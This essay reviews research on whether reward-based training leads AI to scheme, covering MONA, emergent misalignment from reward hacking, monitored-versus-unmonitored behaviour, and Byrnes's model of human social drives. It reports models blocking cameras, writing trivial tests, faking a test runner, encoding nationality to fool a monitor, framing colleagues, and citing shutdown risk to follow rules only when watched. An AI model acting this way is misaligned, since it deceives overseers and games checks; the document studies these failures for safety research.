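The simplest test is a game in which an agent on a small grid pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the score and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 steps and scores 0.9, while blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes 25 steps and scores 1.75. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses 0.01 and earns no approval, because the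 overseer sees no good reason for it. The agent therefore never learns to block the camera, even if nobody knows that this kind of cheating is possible.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data the original researchers released. With ordinary training, a neural network cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended thing 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended thing 99.9 percent of the time. These figures confirm the original results but are not an independent replication.

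In another experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program, and was rewarded if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. Its training score rose, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the training score was lower and the programs were better.

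The third test was about loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and the same figures with more doubt when the applicant was English, then used the difference to decide. The monitor almost never penalized this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its decisions.

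This looks like a small example of premise 3, but the penalty for getting caught may have had little to do with the hiding. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The mathematical result behind MONA is also limited. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present situation, reward and approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer who is approving its current step. MONA therefore doesn't prevent flattery, which takes only one step, and Byrnes's argument starts with small violations of this kind. MONA does remove any reward for a plot whose steps bring a benefit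 only in combination, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still carry out such a plot if its motives came from somewhere other than these rewards.

The approval also has to be independent of what happens afterward. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the cheating came back, because the agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. Overseers could ask a research team or a prediction market for better judgments, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling anyone why.

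In practice, approval would probably come from an imperfect learned model. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera game with networks trained to predict intended behavior and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. This is poor evidence that imperfect approval is safe, since the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

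Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he doubts it could produce a powerful AI. He expects a brain-like AI to get its abilities by trying things and learning from how they turn out, and MONA stops rewards from reaching the earlier steps that led to them. Farquhar and colleagues concede part of this. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. No overseer would have approved it beforehand, so they think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for current systems, partly for this reason.

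But an AI could be very useful without Move 37. Overseers can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have produced, so a MONA agent could become better than the people who train it. How much better is unknown, because the tests so far involve a toy game and two-step language-model tasks. Byrnes's dialogue ends by claiming that behaviorist rewards lead to scheming if they lead to powerful AGI at all. MONA would refute that claim if it produced an AI that could run a large research project and had no wish to escape. If it produced only weaker AIs, the claim would stand, but developers would have a safer option for the work those AIs could do.

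## What training language models has shown

Developers already train language models with behaviorist rewards, and the overseers of that training miss violations. Critics point out that most of these models seem helpful, although one might expect them to be plotting against their developers by now if Byrnes is right about such rewards.

### Imitation and goal-driven search

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imaginary optimist objects that almost no mind anyone has met, human or language model, is a ruthless sociopath. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) Byrnes agrees but doesn't think this is much evidence about the AI he has in mind. An AI that could invent new sciences or run a growing company for years can't be choosing its actions at random, so there must be some explanation for how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks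 only two explanations are viable in practice.

Byrnes distinguishes consequentialism from imitation. A consequentialist AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about, as reinforcement learning agents and planning programs do. Language models learn to imitate during pretraining, when they learn to predict human text. Most people aren't ruthless, so a network that copies them won't be either. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that later reinforcement learning adds little.

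One commenter complains that Byrnes has no interest in the AIs that exist and worries about one he has defined to be worrying. This would be a serious problem if he only claimed that language models are different. But he also claims that the danger returns however language models develop:

- Either language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never go far beyond what people have already worked out. Somebody will eventually build superintelligence in another way, using goal-driven search.
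- Or somebody finds a way for language models to go far beyond human data. Byrnes thinks this would also take goal-driven search, which makes an AI ruthless unless its designers know how to prevent it.

Byrnes expects the first but says it hardly matters which one happens. To explain "far beyond", he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity has invented writing, science and industry since 30,000 BC without any outside teacher, and he asks whether the models would do something similar. He thinks they couldn't do it by taking notes, because nobody can use a large new field such as linear algebra just by having a description of it. They would have to keep changing their own connections, and they would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate. If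 they kept whatever worked, "what works" would be an objective, and after enough changes it would matter more than anything they had learned from human text.

Several commenters reply that human motives might survive this process. An AI that began by imitating people could become very good at pursuing goals while its goals stayed human. Developers could continue character training, which teaches a model to behave like a decent person, as long as the model keeps learning. People judge new experiences by their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Another commenter argues that being a good friend is easier than pretending to be one, because people read each other well and keeping two stories straight takes effort. Byrnes answers that keeping two stories straight is easy, since anyone can discuss the plot of a television show and then the lives of its actors. He thinks lying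 is tiring for emotional reasons that wouldn't apply to a sociopath.

Continued character training is a good answer to the worry about dilution. If one update in ten is character training, and that is still true after a thousand years, the amount of character training grows along with the amount of other training. But somebody has to judge whether the character is good. If they judge it from visible behavior, they will make mistakes, and premises 2 and 3 apply to the character training as well.

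Byrnes's either/or also leaves out combinations, such as an AI that gets its goals from human text and its skill at pursuing them from rewards. Humans are goal-driven but not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and explains it by innate social drives, which he says evolution had to select for specifically. He thinks designers could probably do something similar, but that nobody knows how yet. His either/or therefore applies only if nobody solves that problem, and it depends on imitation not being able to solve it.

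### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. They taught a model a few ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents or by describing the tricks in its instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had actually used and where the tricks worked. One trick was to end the program before any test ran, so no test could fail.

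Once the models started cheating, they also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged research on AI safety and reasoned about harmful goals, though nobody had rewarded them for any of this. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment". It resembles premise 4, in which an AI extends a liking for small violations to much larger ones.

The researchers also prevented most of the spread from cheating to broader misalignment without stopping the cheating. During training, they added a sentence to the model's instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting.

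This result is important for Byrnes's argument because the reward was the same with and without the sentence, and only the meaning of the trick changed. Without the sentence, the model was doing something it knew its developers didn't want. Under the rule for several cues, "breaking the rules" was then present at the reward, which strengthened whatever went with it. With the sentence, the model was following instructions, so that cue was absent. What a model learns from a behaviorist reward therefore depends partly on what it thinks it is doing.

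Other researchers have repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct program would fail and only cheating would earn the reward. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including how often the model tried to expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and models with an inoculation prompt scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

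Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same excuse in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, roughly 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which described cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards, the model defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad behavior, and that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without breaking that link. When they used documents to create a new link between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning, the model picked up that style once it learned to cheat.

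If that explanation is right, a model's stated views are a poor guide to what it will learn from its rewards, and the spread from cheating to sabotage may come from human text, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too. A brain-like AI without that text might not make the connection, or might make a worse one, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

### Excuses that don't always work

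Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculation prompting and two other remedies can hide bad behavior instead of removing it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

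Training a model on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20 percent insecure computer code had a similar result. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in a standard test, but 22.3 percent of the time when asked to write its answers in a format used for code. Training it on 10,000 helpful examples afterwards didn't remove the effect. With inoculation prompting, instructions that looked like the original prompt could bring out the bad behavior, even if they meant the opposite.

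These models had learned something like "behave well except when the situation looks like this", the kind of exception that premise 3 requires. But the exception was about fish or code, not about whether anyone was watching. The researchers also trained the models to copy examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The effect was usually weaker, but did not disappear, when the examples included reasoning or came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning.

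Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had less success reproducing Anthropic's result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on a harder set of coding problems. The models usually learned to cheat, but how misaligned they became varied a lot. The worst model in the main experiments gave misaligned responses 12.8 percent of the time, averaged over six tests. The rate was 65 percent on the test about framing a colleague and 5.5 percent or lower on each of the others. One of the smaller models also became somewhat more misaligned when trained the same way with cheating disabled, so cheating may not explain all of the change.

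Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting. The prompt that asked the model to cheat produced the most misalignment on average, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. When a reader asked about this, they agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much.

They did find one effect that Anthropic hadn't described. In runs with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, like the limit on chatbot training that Byrnes mentions, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty made the cheating harder to see, which is slight evidence for premise 2.

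The clearest evidence against a general spread from reward hacking to misalignment comes from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wider range of tasks that could be cheated, without telling them about any of the tricks. The models found the tricks themselves, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. On one set of tasks, the researchers varied the tests so that no single trick should have worked everywhere, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a fake one that always reported success.

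The cheating carried over to some tasks outside the training, such as a chess game against a strong program. But the models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests for misalignment before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after. The researchers also tried to cause wider misalignment by telling the GPT-OSS model during training that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that it must never cheat. The model soon went back to cheating but still didn't become misaligned in other ways.

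Yudelson and Ivanov don't know why their result differs from Anthropic's. Their two models became broadly misaligned when trained to copy insecure code, so they are capable of it. The invented documents in the earlier experiments may have taught those models to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps a villain's. It is also possible that models which need many different tricks learn only those tricks, or that Yudelson and Ivanov's training was too short. The result matters for premise 4 because it shows that a model can earn reward through hundreds of violations without going on to broader misbehavior.

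### Behaving differently when watched

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. These are closer to scheming than cheating on a test is. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to read a set of rules against covert actions and reason about them before acting. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent on 26 evaluations unlike those in its training.

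But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the training made such remarks more common. The models also acted covertly less often when they were thinking about being tested than when they weren't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests. Byrnes's objection to honeypots predicts this difficulty, but the result is also compatible with a model that mostly learned the rules.

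*Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026) is the closest test so far of how rewards and supervision interact. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues first gave the model Kimi K2.6 some traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce, including a strong wish to help as many people as possible. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in settings where a company rule got in the way of helping. In one, the model was a sales agent that had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who only needed the free one. The reward depended on how well the model did the task and whether it followed the rule.

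The researchers rewarded the model only in sessions where it could find signs that somebody was monitoring it, so it earned the same reward whether it always followed the rule or followed it only when watched. Before reinforcement learning, the gap between how often the model followed the rule with and without monitoring was 1 to 18 percentage points across the three settings. Afterwards, it was 43 to 95 points. When the trained model followed the rule under monitoring, it reasoned about the consequences of being caught in 92 to 100 percent of cases, up from 2 to 26 percent before training. For example, it might reason that if a reviewer saw it break the rule, the company might switch it off, and it could no longer help anyone.

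This is less alarming than it sounds. The model broke a rule that harmed customers in order to help them, and it did no worse on a separate test of whether models scheme to protect themselves. The researchers had chosen the wording of the tasks partly because it produced a lot of this kind of reasoning, and the model was told in the company's written policy that breaking the rule could lead the company to stop using it. The effect appeared fully in one other open model and partly in a second, but not in a third family of models.

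The most important comparison is with a control model that went through the same reinforcement learning without the added traits. In two of the three settings, it did not learn to behave differently when unmonitored. In the third it did to some extent, apparently because it took the company's policy more seriously when monitored, not because it was calculating. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that the traits, not reinforcement learning alone, were responsible.

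The result therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 3. Hidden violations received no extra reward, since the researchers never rewarded the model in unmonitored sessions. The rewards strengthened an existing motive and could not remove it. If hidden violations had also received more reward, as they do in Byrnes's argument, the effect would presumably have been stronger, but the experiment didn't test that.

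Models not altered in this way seem to scheme much less. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues report that in 2026 Hopman and colleagues tested leading AI agents in realistic settings and found that scheming was rare and easily disrupted unless the prompt encouraged it. This counts against the idea that current training reliably produces schemers. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it were sure of success, because few tests can create that certainty.

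### Where the motives came from

Byrnes bases his reply about language models on the claim that their abilities come mostly from imitation. A commenter objects that companies now use much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2025, when the papers he cites were written. Byrnes answers that spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining doesn't necessarily make the effects of pretraining irrelevant. This is a fair point, because a reward usually conveys far less information than a page of text.

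In some of the experiments above, reinforcement learning mostly built on knowledge and tendencies the model already had, which fits his view. GPT-OSS started out more willing to cheat than Kimi, and it learned to cheat more easily when trained on cheatable tasks. On one set of real software problems, Kimi never found a way to cheat, so it was never rewarded for cheating there. Training on 200 million tokens of documents did not undo what Jose and Stastny's model had learned about cheating in pretraining.

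Reinforcement learning could still change the model's behavior quickly. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used only 20 steps of it, which can't have taught their model much about the world, but they turned an occasional habit into a consistent one. An AI can therefore get its abilities from imitation and still learn from rewards when to use them. If so, Byrnes can't explain the good behavior of language models by the source of their abilities alone. His critics also can't assume that human motives will last through much more training.

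### Which motives training selects

Many different motives can produce the same rewarded behavior, so researchers have tried to work out which ones training tends to produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* builds on the behavioral selection model, in which a motive is "fit" if the behavior it causes makes training keep it, as natural selection keeps a useful trait.

Suppose a coding AI always passes its tests. It may be a fitness-seeker, which wants the reward or something closely connected to it. It may be a schemer, which wants something else, such as power in ten years' time, and passes the tests so that its developers will keep using it. Or it may be a kludge, a collection of habits such as "write tidy code" and "change the test file if nothing protects it", which together happen to earn high scores. All three get the same reward. (Redwood uses "schemer" more narrowly than Byrnes,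 who would also include a reward-seeker that was waiting for a chance to take over.)

Redwood Research gives reasons to expect fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies to every task, so every reward strengthens it, while a kludge needs a different habit for each kind of task. But a schemer also has to remember why it is cooperating and check whether it should stop. If it never uses this extra reasoning in training, the reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This resembles Belrose and Pope's argument about secret plots, and Byrnes's reply to them applies here too.

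An AI that wants reward for its current task may be fairly easy to detect. Its developers could honestly offer it control of its own reward inside an isolated computer, and it might well accept, because it doesn't care what they do afterwards. A schemer would probably refuse. Redwood worries most about what happens if the developers then train the AI until it refuses such offers. They may get an honest AI, but they may also get one that wants to stay in use and has learned to be patient. Companies in a race that detect the problem would have to choose between using an AI they know is misaligned, training away the warning signs, and falling behind. Byrnes fears that ordinary debugging could lead to the same outcome.

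In the anti-scheming study by Apollo and OpenAI, some models had begun to reason about reward without anyone training them to. Another proposal, *Physics of RL*, uses equations to describe when a model will come to think about reward. In the equations, a model can approach a task either by thinking about how it will be graded or by using skills specific to that task. Training strengthens whichever approach does better, and the model gets better at an approach by using it, so the two compete.

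A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1 attempt out of 100, and these attempts succeed 60 percent of the time. Its task-specific skills succeed only 40 percent of the time at first. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by the ratio of the two success rates, which is 1.5 in the first round. Practice raises the success rate of the task-specific skills by 4 percentage points a round, so after five rounds they are just as good. By then the odds have grown by a factor of

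(0.60/0.40) × (0.60/0.44) × (0.60/0.48) × (0.60/0.52) × (0.60/0.56) ≈ 3.16

The model now thinks about the grader in about 3 percent of its attempts, and training does not reward it for doing so more often.

If a model trains on several kinds of task at once, it has to learn task-specific skills separately for each kind. But the habit of thinking about the grader is useful for all of them, so each kind multiplies the odds by 3.16.

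| Kinds of task | Attempts that consider the grader after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 8 | 99% |

If the model had started by thinking about the grader in only 1 attempt out of 1,000, it would have needed six kinds of task instead of four to reach 50 percent. More varied training makes a model more likely to think about reward, and the less often it does so at the start, the more variety it needs to make the habit common. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with more realistic assumptions, in which task-specific skills also carry over a little.

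The starting point matters as much as the variety of tasks. In the simplified version with one kind of task, a model that initially considers the grader in half of its attempts ends up doing so in 76 percent, while the model that started at 1 percent ends at 3 percent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the same tendency "rich-get-richer". This fits the experiment on monitored sessions, where the same rewards had different effects on models with different traits.

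Yudelson and Ivanov's results are harder to fit to the model, because a general drive to get reward didn't develop even though their tasks were varied. They would have expected such a drive to improve the language models' scores on every task with a reward to exploit. Instead, the language models did much better on tasks like those in training and often didn't look for an exploit elsewhere. In a maze task, a language model could have searched the computer for the file that calculated the reward. The few times one did, it used what it found. The learned behavior looks like a kludge. The tasks may still have been too similar, since nearly all of them involved software. Thinking about the grader may also take more effort than it is worth, and a commenter notes that the equations leave this effort out.

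Nobody has yet checked the equations against a real training run. The equations also don't distinguish good motives from bad ones. A health assistant that forces its user to exercise until the step count goes up would be dangerous even if it never thought about its reward.

### What the experiments can decide

Premise 2, that overseers miss some violations, has the strongest support. Models cheat on tests that their designers thought were secure, and some describe doing honest work while they cheat.

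The evidence for premise 3 is more limited. Conditional misalignment shows that models readily learn exceptions, and the experiment with Kimi K2.6 shows that an exception for unmonitored sessions can grow under rewards that don't favor it. No study here rewarded a model more for undetected violations than for following the rules, punished detected violations, and then checked whether the model learned to tell the two apart. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment comes closer, but it is unclear whether the penalty caused the hiding.

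The results conflict on premise 4, that an AI extends small violations to large plots. Anthropic's models and Jose and Stastny's models went from cheating to sabotage or framing a colleague, Golechha and colleagues' models did so unevenly, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models didn't. Inoculation prompting counts against the strong version of the premise because it separates the rewarded act from the wider change in motive. But it works by giving the model an honest reason for the act, which an overseer can do only for violations they already expect, and Byrnes's argument is about violations nobody thought of.

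These studies don't settle what a brain-like AI would do, since every model in them was first trained on human text. Byrnes has said he would "DEFINITELY" be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, without any pretraining, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed kind after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognizable language. The first experiment would test his argument fairly directly, but it would require a model that became capable without learning from people, and he says nobody has invented that technology yet.

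## How human social drives may read the brain's own thoughts

People plan ahead and learn from rewards, but most wouldn't betray a friend just because they were sure of getting away with it. Byrnes thinks this is because some human rewards depend on thoughts. Somebody who imagines a friend in pain feels bad immediately, even if nobody is watching. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes how the brain could produce such rewards.

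In Byrnes's model, the hardwired Steering Subsystem issues rewards, but everything a person knows is in the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. Byrnes compares this knowledge to a huge number of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184", with no labels that a hardwired circuit could use. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, you may feel very differently than if he tells you that Fang does. The genome can't contain anything about Xiu or Fang, so some general mechanism has to connect the learned idea with the innate reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth part of his series, only illustrated the kind of algorithm that might solve it, while the 2024 proposal is much more specific.

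### From seeing a person to thinking of one

The proposal starts with crude detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Some respond to simple patterns of shape and movement. A spider detector, for example, may respond to a scuttling centipede and miss a venomous spider that sits still. Other detectors respond to human faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. Byrnes thinks these detectors for people all switch on one shared signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

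The detectors work only while the person is there, so Byrnes adds a short-term predictor, one of the Thought Assessors, which learns to predict the person signal from the current thought. Whenever you see or hear your friend Ahmed, the detectors supply the correct output, and the predictor strengthens its connections to whatever you are thinking, including your idea of Ahmed. Later, that idea alone makes the predictor fire. The Steering Subsystem can then use the prediction to switch on the person signal, even though Ahmed is miles away.

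This predictor is much like a probe. Engineers usually train a probe on examples that people have labeled, whereas the brain's labels come from its own face and voice detectors.

The brain also has to work out how Ahmed feels, which Byrnes explains in terms of attention. Normally, the brain's model of feelings has to fit the signals coming from the body. Byrnes suggests that when the person signal comes on, the Steering Subsystem makes the brain ignore those signals for a fraction of a second. The model then settles on whatever feelings best fit the rest of the current thought, which is about Ahmed. If he has just dropped his phone in a lake, the model represents dismay.

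Suppose your boss, Zoe, is a tyrant, and talking to her is stressful. Byrnes thinks the brain has at least two predictors of physiological arousal, the body's state of alertness or tension. One uses what you see, so it learns to predict your tension whenever Zoe walks toward you. The other uses your model of feelings. Most of the time it only predicts that you are tense when you feel tense, but during the brief gap in attention, the model represents Zoe's feelings, so this predictor fires if Zoe seems tense. The Steering Subsystem therefore gets one signal for how the situation feels to you and another for how Zoe seems to feel. The second predictor has to stop learning during the gap, or it would learn that Zoe's tension doesn't predict your own arousal.

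If this is right, social drives can respond directly to other people's feelings but not to their other thoughts. A hardwired circuit has signals for tension, pain and pleasure, but it has no concept of a saxophone, so it can't react to the fact that Zoe is looking at one.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes combines these signals in what he calls the "compassion / spite circuit". A simplified version of it is

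reward = stakes × friendliness × perceived feeling

Your reward is the product of the other person's perceived feeling, your friendliness toward them, and the stakes. The perceived feeling is positive if they seem pleased and negative if they seem unhappy. Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The stakes depend on how much your arousal rises when you notice the person, which is usually more for a boss than for a neighbor. If a friend with friendliness 1 and stakes 1 seems miserable (−1), your reward is −1. If the stakes are 3, it is −3. If an enemy with friendliness −1 and stakes 1 seems miserable, your reward is +1, which is schadenfreude. The reward is non-behaviorist because it depends on what your brain represents about the other person.

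In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

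Byrnes thinks the desire for approval comes from the same circuit rather than a separate one. When Ahmed turns and looks you in the eye, your face and eye-contact detectors respond strongly. Ahmed is almost certainly thinking about you, so any pleasure you detect in him then is usually pleasure at seeing you. After many such moments, you learn to want Ahmed to be pleased with you, not just pleased. The same thing happens when somebody says "hey" to get your attention.

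This could also explain why some people care a lot about being admired and less about other people's happiness. They may react strongly to eye contact but hardly notice somebody at the edge of their vision. Byrnes infers that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should be more interested in status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked whether they are.

Sympathy Reward makes people feel bad about a friend's suffering, and they can stop feeling bad either by helping or by looking away and thinking about something else. Looking away is often easier, so Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone pays attention to the friend at all. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine other people admiring your compassion. Another part is anxiety, which can force attention back to an unpleasant thought.

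### Why closing your eyes doesn't cure the fear

Both rewards can come from thinking alone. Suppose an important person said something confusing to you an hour ago, and you now realize it was a compliment. You get the reward at that moment, although nothing outside your head has changed. This is generalization upstream of the reward signal, which also keeps people afraid of a spider they can no longer see. The value function generalizes too, but only downstream of the signal, and a numerical example with the spider shows why that isn't enough.

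Suppose the sight of a big spider gives a reward of −1, and nothing else does. The thought of a spider hidden behind the sofa resembles the sight of one, so your value function at first gives it a value of −0.6. But thinking about the hidden spider brings no penalty, so the prediction error is +0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the thought's value rises to −0.3, then to −0.15. After ten thoughts it is about −0.0006, and the fear is almost gone.

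If a short-term predictor also responds to the thought, and the Steering Subsystem issues a reward of −0.6 as a result, the reward matches the value function's prediction. There is no prediction error, so the fear lasts. You may still feel a little better with your eyes closed, but you have a good reason to find the spider or leave the room.

This only moves the problem to the predictor, which also learns. The spider detector doesn't fire when you think of the hidden spider. If the predictor learned from those occasions, it would stop responding to the thought, and your fear would fade after all.

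### When the predictor learns

Byrnes proposes that while a person is imagining or remembering something, the predictor keeps responding but stops learning. He gives the example of somebody who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when their brainstem detects a spider. If the predictor learned immediately, it would connect fear with Taylor Swift. In his account, a reflex instead pulls the person's attention to the spider, and the predictor learns from the thought that follows.

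*Reward Function Design* applies the same idea to people. Suppose each meeting with Ahmed moves the predictor's response to the thought of him halfway toward 1, and after three meetings you think about him ten times while he is away.

| Version of the predictor | Response after three meetings | Response after ten thoughts of absent Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| Always learns | 0.875 | 0.0009 |
| Learns only when people are present | 0.875 | 0.875 |

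If the predictor always learned, the thought of Ahmed would soon stop switching on the person signal. You could then cheat him while he was away and feel no displeasure, and the extra money would teach you to do it again. If the predictor stops learning, the idea of cheating him still produces displeasure, and your value function, which keeps learning, learns that cheating him feels bad.

Byrnes says that the version that learns only when people are present is a simplification. If the predictor learned only then, it would never encounter a case without a person, so it could learn to respond to everything. His arrangement for spiders avoids this because the predictor learns whenever you pay attention to what you see, including an empty chair. This works only if you aren't thinking about Ahmed while you look at the chair. Byrnes argues that you wouldn't be, because paying attention to a sight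 forces your thoughts to be about it.

Nobody's attention is that strict, and Byrnes points out that brief lapses are common and hard to notice. These lapses wouldn't necessarily ruin the mechanism. If the predictor wrongly learned from one thought of absent Ahmed after each meeting, its response would alternate between about 0.33 and 0.67. Your sympathy for him would be weaker but wouldn't disappear. If lapses were much more common than meetings, it would nearly disappear.

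### Omega's offers and the AI that nobody catches

Byrnes compares the two kinds of reward in a thought experiment called "Omega hates aliens", which *Reward Function Design* reproduces. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust gets into the eye of an intelligent alien, so far away that nothing there could ever affect him. In return, Omega prevents 100,000 people from getting HIV. No one will ever know. Byrnes would press the button.

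Omega comes back every day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button destroys a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens, and in return Byrnes's spouse gets a small bubble tea. Again, no one will ever know, but Byrnes would refuse.

In Byrnes's argument about scheming, the AI also gets more and more serious opportunities to do harm without being punished. He expects the AI to take them and sees no reason to think otherwise.

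He answers that pressing the button would hurt him, because he would know about the aliens and thinking about them would be painful. He considers this pain as real as that of stubbing a toe. Suppose the bubble tea is worth +0.1 and the thought of the dead aliens −5. His reward for pressing the button would be −4.9, so he would learn not to press it again. The AI, in contrast, gets a positive reward for an unnoticed violation, because its reward function takes no account of what the AI knows it has done.

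Byrnes thinks he would care about aliens he has never met because his predictor learned from people and responds to anything he thinks of in a similar way to people. The aliens may have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they might never set off a human's innate detectors even if they landed in his garden. The predictor doesn't unlearn its response when he thinks about them.

The thought experiment shows what Byrnes expects he would do, and most people would probably say the same, but it is weaker evidence about why. He has never pressed such a button, so his refusal could come from values he learned elsewhere. An AI with purely behaviorist rewards might also refuse its first opportunity to escape if its overseers had punished it for something similar. The two explanations differ in what would happen after a hundred presses. If sympathy is a reward, each press would hurt as long as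 he thought about the aliens, though he might learn to press the button without thinking about them.

Byrnes's account of distant suffering makes this more likely. When a commenter under *Social drives 1* points out that people often feel numb when a disaster has many victims, Byrnes replies that reading about a faraway earthquake is very abstract and several steps removed from the signals the circuit depends on. Unseen aliens are even more remote, so sympathy for them should be fairly weak. If he would still refuse after many offers, something else must contribute to his refusal, and Approval Reward is the obvious candidate.

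### Pride

Someone who does something admirable can get Approval Reward later, when a friend finds out, and a fainter version immediately, by imagining the friend's reaction. Byrnes thinks this fainter reward is pride. If your friends like baggy jeans, you feel a little proud when you wear them, because you briefly imagine your friends seeing you. He guesses that some people imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

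Pride could also explain private guilt. In another comment, a reader objects that people feel guilty even when they are confident nobody will find out. Byrnes answers that they can still have some of the reaction they would have to being found out. On his account, a predictor trained on occasions when other people did know produces this reaction, and believing you are safe doesn't retrain it.

Byrnes also thinks pride is a safer kind of desire, because it is non-consequentialist. A consequentialist desire is about how the world will be after you act, usually long after, while a non-consequentialist desire can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. For example, a customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, over and over. This wastes money if the customer only cares which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy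 making the waiter run back and forth.

This distinction matters for control of an AI because an AI that wants humans to end up in control could take power now and give it back in fifty years. Wanting humans to remain in control rules that out. Pride similarly rewards you for what you are doing and thinking now. Someone proud of their honesty can't get that pride today by lying and planning to be honest next year. Byrnes therefore thinks that pride doesn't directly lead to long-range planning, or to the deception that such plans often need.

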